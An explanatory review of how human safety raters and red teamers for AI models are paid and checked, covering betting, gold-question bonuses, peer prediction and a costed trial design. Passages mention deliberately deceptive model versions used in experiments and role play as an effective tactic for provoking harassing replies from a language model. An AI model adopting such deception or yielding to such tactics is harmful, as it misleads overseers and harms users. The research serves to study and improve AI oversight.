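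In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) ran a small preregistered test of whether betting makes models better forecasters. Three models predicted whether six others would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In half of the runs, they also bet an invented currency on each prediction, and the true answers settled the bets. Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Accuracy rose more from the first round to the last with betting (12.0 percentage points) than without it (2.9), partly because it started lower.

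The size of the bets was more informative. Predictions with at least 40,000 coins behind them were right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for those with 1,000 or fewer. But the models' funds and accuracy both grew from round to round, so the largest bets may partly reflect late rounds instead of confidence. Todasco also didn't compare the bets with asking the models how sure they were. Target betting would not provide this signal, because every bet carries the same prize.

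### What carries over to people

Training on a payment formula makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely even if the model doesn't understand the formula, but human raters have to understand it or trust the developer's account of it. A reviewer whose pay depends on the probability that a language model assigns to somebody else's paragraph can hardly check the calculation, and experiments by Danz and colleagues suggest that giving her more detail may not help.

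Training may also uncover weaknesses that people would miss in a scheme. Qiu and colleagues trained on answers they had already scored, so the model couldn't try new answers to find out what the expert would reward. Repeated rounds of training against the same expert would be a harder test. No test on models can show whether a payment is enough to make someone read a long, distressing conversation, since a model isn't tempted to skip it.

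Models built in similar ways may share errors, as raters do when they all copy the same chatbot. In the 5% pool, a careful rater averages 0.016 per item under Qiu and colleagues' formula. If the expert had learned that two copies of one model always give the same verdict, each copy would average about 0.40, roughly 24 times as much, even if their verdicts had nothing to do with harm.

Qiu and colleagues partly address this by testing equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of three models from different companies. Weaker experts again did better, so the method doesn't seem to depend only on honest answers resembling each other or on an honest majority. But these models may still have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. Human raters can share errors too, especially if they all had the same training, but they are unlikely to agree as completely as copies of one model.

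The results on measurement integrity probably matter more for people than for models. Training a model can average out noise in the payments over thousands of answers, but a contractor who reads every item and earns less than a colleague who clicks through without reading may reasonably conclude that reading doesn't raise their pay, or leave.

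## How safety raters are paid and checked in practice

Published accounts of how AI developers manage raters describe simpler methods than betting or peer prediction. In the well-known papers that Coyne surveys, most of them from 2019 to 2022, developers controlled quality mainly by choosing raters carefully, checking some of their answers and dropping those who did badly. The models in those papers are now several generations old, and practice may have changed since.

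Coyne examines four decisions: who does the rating, what instructions they get, how the developer checks their work, and how it combines their votes. Technical reports often give only partial reasons for these decisions, or none. Pay isn't among the four, so the survey doesn't show what raters earned or whether their pay depended on their answers.

### Choosing and dropping raters

OpenAI's researchers wanted the raters for InstructGPT to judge as they did. They compared applicants' rankings of outputs with their own and graded applicants' written replies to sensitive prompts. They also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that different groups would find sensitive. Once hired, raters could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

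In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose people whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, and didn't screen them for agreement, though they banned a few for very poor work. They hoped that varied ratings from many people would be worth as much as a smaller set with more checking. That same year, researchers at DeepMind asked raters narrower questions, such as whether a reply was threatening or offered financial advice.

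The threat of removal is also an incentive, and it may matter more than any bonus to someone who depends on the work. A developer that drops raters for disagreeing too often therefore gives the rest a reason to conform, even if it pays everyone a flat fee. In the running example, a careful rater agrees with a careful colleague on 81.3% of items, while a rater who marks everything "safe" without reading it agrees with that colleague on 86.5%. A developer that dropped anyone below 85% agreement would eventually remove the careful rater and keep the other.

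Vague instructions can also lower agreement among raters. OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne suspects instructions like this partly explain why raters in these projects often disagreed.

When several people rate the same item, the developer can record the majority's answer or the share who gave each answer. Recording only the majority's answer loses useful information. In the running example, an item that two out of three raters flag has a 43% chance of being harmful, and one that all three flag has a 96% chance, but a majority vote labels both "harmful" in the training data.

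Some researchers would rather choose whose votes count. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning", in which the developer models each rater separately and chooses which groups determine the result and in what proportions. Coyne reports that they found a filter for toxic comments looked less accurate when they properly counted the labels of minority groups. The groups disagreed about what was toxic, so no filter could satisfy all of them.

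### How much raters agree

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) collects figures from early projects. Raters agreed with each other 76% of the time at OpenAI and 63% of the time at Anthropic. Neither figure is specific to safety, and OpenAI had selected its raters partly for agreement. If raters were choosing between two equally popular options, they would agree half the time by chance, and the figures would be about 0.52 and 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

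The raters' backgrounds also differed. According to Lodoen and Orchard, about half of OpenAI's crowd workers came from the Philippines and Bangladesh, while Anthropic's were largely white. But because the companies also selected raters differently, these figures can't show how much background affects agreement.

Agreement on safety also depends on how common harm is. The next table applies the running example's raters to two pools.

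| Share of pool that is harmful | How often two raters agree | Agreement by chance | Agreement beyond chance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81.3% | 76.6% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 50.5% | 0.49 |

The raters are equally good in both pools, but they look better in the first by the plain percentage and in the second by the corrected figure. Outsiders therefore learn very little about a developer's raters if it reports agreement without the share of harmful items.

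The type of harm matters too. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, for instance, agreed least about suicide and self-harm.

High agreement may simply mean that raters are using the same chatbot. Firms have dismissed contractors for this, but we can't tell how common it is from dismissals, which include only the people who were caught. Overall agreement is also a poor measure, because it would barely change. If a fifth of raters copied a chatbot that was exactly as accurate as a careful person, agreement in the 5% pool would rise only from 81.3% to 82.0%.

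### Paying a bonus on gold questions

A developer can also test raters with gold questions, items whose answers it already trusts. These work like the random checks in the section on other payment schemes, except that the developer has the trusted verdict before the rater answers and can use the same item to test many raters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses how raters would respond to a bonus that depends on such a test.

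The company in their model can't see how carefully a rater works. In one version, she judges a share θ of the items carefully and answers the rest by tossing a coin. The company estimates θ by finding the value that makes her answers to *n* gold questions most likely. It pays her a base wage regardless and adds a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

Suppose each gold question has two possible answers and a careful rater never gets one wrong. Her chance of a right answer is then

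θ + (1 − θ) / 2

If she gets 36 out of 40 right, the company estimates that she judged 80% of the items carefully.

More gold questions let the company measure a fixed level of effort more precisely, but a rater who knows the rules can change her effort in response. Suppose she needs 32 right answers out of 40 for the bonus. If she judges only 70% of items carefully, she passes 86% of the time. If the company uses 400 gold questions and asks for 320 right answers, she passes more than 99% of the time with the same effort, because luck matters less. The company can raise the pass mark, but raters will again do just enough to be fairly sure of passing.

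Liu and colleagues prove that the company gains less from extra checks because the rater adjusts her effort. If her effort never changed, the uncertainty about whether she passes would shrink exponentially as the number of gold questions, *n*, grew. When she adjusts her effort, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), even with the best bonus the company can design. The company's loss from not being able to observe her effort shrinks at the same rate, so going from 25 gold questions to 100 would cut the loss by a little more than half. The proof assumes that raters dislike risk and that each further increase in care is harder for them than the last.

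The model also suggests using questions whose answers are certain, so that a wrong answer is a sign of carelessness and not of a different opinion. These questions should look like all the others, or raters will save their effort for them. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred, since raters can exploit a small set more easily.

To find candidates for gold questions, they use a reward model that estimates the probability that people would prefer one reply to another. They choose the pairs for which this probability is furthest from one half, and human experts can then remove any that still look doubtful. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

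Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific to compare two kinds of gold question. Each person chose the safer reply in each of nine pairs. They earned £1, plus 50p if they got both gold questions right. Half saw ordinary-looking gold questions that the reward model had scored with high confidence. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular reply.

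| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: people who got both gold questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: people who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate raters from less accurate ones somewhat better than the instructed questions did. The evidence is weak, because 11 percentage points on seven pairs is less than one answer per person, and each group had only 45 people. One instruction also told people to pick a reply that explained how to humiliate a former partner online. Anyone who missed the instruction and chose the safer reply, as the task otherwise required, failed that check. This may have made the instructed questions look less useful than they are.

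The experiment can't show whether the bonus made people work harder, because everyone could earn it, but the size of the incentive is easy to estimate. Someone who guesses has a 25% chance of getting both gold questions right, for an expected bonus of 12.5p, while someone who reads carefully can expect close to 50p. Spread over nine pairs, the difference is about 4p a pair, similar to the 3 cents an item that target betting offers in the 5% pool with a $1 prize.

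The two rules for choosing gold questions also conflict. Questions with certain answers tend to be easy, so a rater who skims may pass the test and still miss harm that takes close reading to find. A chatbot would probably pass too, since a language model helped to choose the questions. If the reward model has never learned a coded slur, it may rate the reply that contains it as better, with high confidence. A rater who recognises the slur would then lose her bonus, unless an expert reviewer had caught the model's mistake.

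Rare harm causes another problem when raters judge single items instead of pairs. As with random checks, a rater who always says "safe" will do well if only 5% of the gold questions are harmful, as in the pool. The developer therefore has to include enough plainly harmful gold questions, but raters may notice that these are more common and more blatant than the harm they usually see.

### Separating red teamers from validators

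In red teaming, the people who attack a model often also judge whether they succeeded. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) proposes separating these jobs. Red teamers would earn more for provoking outputs that were more harmful or more novel. Separate raters, called validators, would check that each attempt fitted the model's intended use, decide whether the output was unwanted and assess its severity.

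An independent organiser would recruit both groups. The developer would pay for the exercise, as companies pay for their own audits, but would have no part in judging the results. Separating the two groups matters because red teamers paid for harmful outputs have a reason to exaggerate how harmful theirs were.

Rehse and colleagues say that each role needs its own incentive scheme, but they give a payment rule only for the red teamers, not for the validators. A validator on a flat fee could approve everything without reading it. An organiser that wanted more business from developers might prefer lenient validators, which is a familiar worry about auditors whose clients choose them.

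Target betting would suit the validation of red-team outputs fairly well. The validator would bet either on the output she has just read or on another chosen at random from the same exercise, and the organiser would have a panel settle a sample of the bets. Harmful outputs should be more common than in everyday use because red teamers are trying to provoke them, so the prizes could be smaller. The organiser would have to hide which red teamer produced each output, or validators might expect more harm from successful red teamers' outputs before reading them.

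### Replacing validators with a classifier

The same researchers used no human validators when they tested part of their proposal. *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026) reports two experiments in which 1,075 people on Prolific tried to make a small language model produce harassment. OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier, scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harassment. A second program scored a reply's novelty by how much its meaning differed from that of the most similar earlier reply in the same group.

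Some participants earned a bonus based only on how harassing the replies were. For the others, the bonus was based on harassment multiplied by novelty, which was meant to stop them from repeating each other's discoveries. For equally harassing replies, the novelty rule could never pay more than the simpler rule in the first experiment, and could never pay less in the second. By comparing the two experiments, Walter could check whether differences in pay explained the results.

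| Average score | First experiment: paid for harassment | First experiment: paid for both | Second experiment: paid for harassment | Second experiment: paid for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Paying for both goals seems to have backfired. Participants provoked less harassment, and the replies were hardly more novel. The drop in harassment is fairly clear (p = 0.005 and 0.016). The drop in the combined score is borderline (p = 0.050 and 0.074 in two-sided tests), and the researchers had predicted a rise. Walter thinks pursuing two goals divided people's attention, since the same tactics produced less harassment when novelty also counted. A developer might see a similar effect if it paid raters for both careful judgements and unusual findings.

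A classifier avoids several problems with human validators, who have to be paid to read carefully, can get upset, and can collude with red teamers. It is also much faster. Rehse and colleagues explain in their 2025 draft that automatic scoring let participants see at once whether an attempt had worked, so they could adapt during the chat.

But a classifier can't do everything Rehse and colleagues wanted from validators, who they argued were essential because the same output can be acceptable in one context and harmful in another. Invented facts, for example, are fine in a story but not in political news. The classifier in the experiments scored only the harassing content of the model's reply. Role play was one of the most effective tactics, averaging a harassment score of 0.52 in the first experiment among people paid only for harassment. A human validator might have judged some of those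 replies to be ordinary insults from a fictional villain.

The score also doesn't establish how much harassment is too much. Walter therefore repeated the analysis using only replies above a minimum score, and the results changed. With a minimum of 0.5, people paid for both goals had the higher combined score in the first experiment (0.330 against 0.310), but there was no clear difference in the second. With a minimum of 0.75, they had a clear advantage only in the second experiment. Validators could have helped decide which minimum matched real harm.

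Red teamers paid according to a classifier's scores will also look for replies that it scores as more harmful than they are. They earn nothing for finding harm it can't detect, which is often the harm a developer most needs to find. A reasonable compromise would be to show red teamers the automatic score immediately and base their final pay on human verdicts for a random sample of outputs. This would require fewer validators, but they would still need to be paid well.

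### A possible trial of target betting

Liu and colleagues and Walter didn't pay anyone by target betting or peer prediction, and the proposal for separate validators leaves their pay open. A trial of target betting on real safety ratings would be affordable if the items were short. Suppose each rater reads 40 chatbot replies to everyday health questions, at about 30 seconds each, and 5% of the replies are harmful. The trial could have three arms with 300 raters in each:

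| Arm | What the rater decides | Pay for 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Whether the item is harmful | $22.25 |
| Bets without prizes | Whether this item or a random one is more likely to get at least three flags from a panel of five | $22.25 |
| Target betting | The same | $5, plus $5 for each winning bet |

The middle arm is needed because target betting changes both the question and the pay. If both betting arms did better than the flat-fee arm, the question might be the reason. The difference between the two betting arms would show the effect of the pay.

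The $5 prize is based on the earlier estimate that reading an item carefully is worth about 3.1 cents when the prize is $1. At 30 seconds an item, that is $3.72 an hour, too little to motivate somebody who values her time at $15 an hour. With a $5 prize, reading is worth 15.5 cents an item, slightly more than the 12.5 cents of time it takes. An honest rater would win an average of $17.25, so all three arms would pay about the same. The experimenter also guarantees $5 because about 3% of honest raters would win nothing. These figures assume raters as accurate as those in the running example, so the experimenter should run a small pilot and adjust the prize.

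Three experts would label the replies before the trial, and nobody else would see their labels until all the bets were in. These experts should not be on the panel that settles the bets. Otherwise, raters could look accurate just because they had learned to predict the panel.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of worked answers with expert comments, is a useful model for the labels. It records whether an answer is flawed, and also where the error is or what is wrong. In the parts that experts judged sentence by sentence, it leaves out any sentence without a majority verdict. A safety trial should instead keep contested replies and analyse them separately, because honest raters may differ on them.

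The main outcome would be the share of harmful replies that raters flag minus the share of harmless replies they flag. A rater who doesn't read the replies scores zero on average, whether she flags everything or nothing. Careful raters in the running example score 70 percentage points.

On five random items, the experimenter would also ask raters directly whether the reply looked harmful and which sentence was the problem. A rater who calls a reply harmful but bet on the random item has probably misunderstood the bet or expects the panel to miss the harm. Comparing the sentence she chose with the experts' notes would show whether she noticed the same problem. The experimenter has to ask after both flags and non-flags, because extra work only after flags would discourage flagging.

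Each arm would produce about 600 readings of harmful replies, enough to estimate the difference between two arms to within about 5 percentage points. The margin would be slightly wider if each person's answers tend to be alike. In the counting experiment by Baillon and colleagues, peer betting led to a 16-point rise in the share of tasks on which people made an effort. A similar rise in careful reading would increase the main outcome by about 11 points, which this trial should detect.

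With a pool of 1,000 replies, the costs would be roughly as follows, before any platform fees:

- 900 raters at $22.25 each would cost $20,025.
- A panel of five, spending a minute on each of the 1,000 replies at $30 an hour, would cost $2,500.
- Three experts, spending a minute on each of 1,200 candidate replies at $150 an hour, would cost $9,000. The extra 200 candidates give the experimenter some choice in assembling a pool with 5% harmful replies.

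The total cost is about $31,500. A $1 prize would save about $12,400, but if it had no effect, nobody could tell whether the method had failed or the prize was too small. Adding an arm with a gold-question bonus would cost another $6,675. It would also leave fewer harmful replies for measuring accuracy, because each rater sees only two on average and at least one of them would have to be a gold question.

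Longer conversations would be more realistic but much more expensive. If each took two minutes to read, a rater could rate only ten in the same time, and the prize would have to be $20. The trial would then need four times as many raters for the same precision, and their pay alone would be about $80,000.
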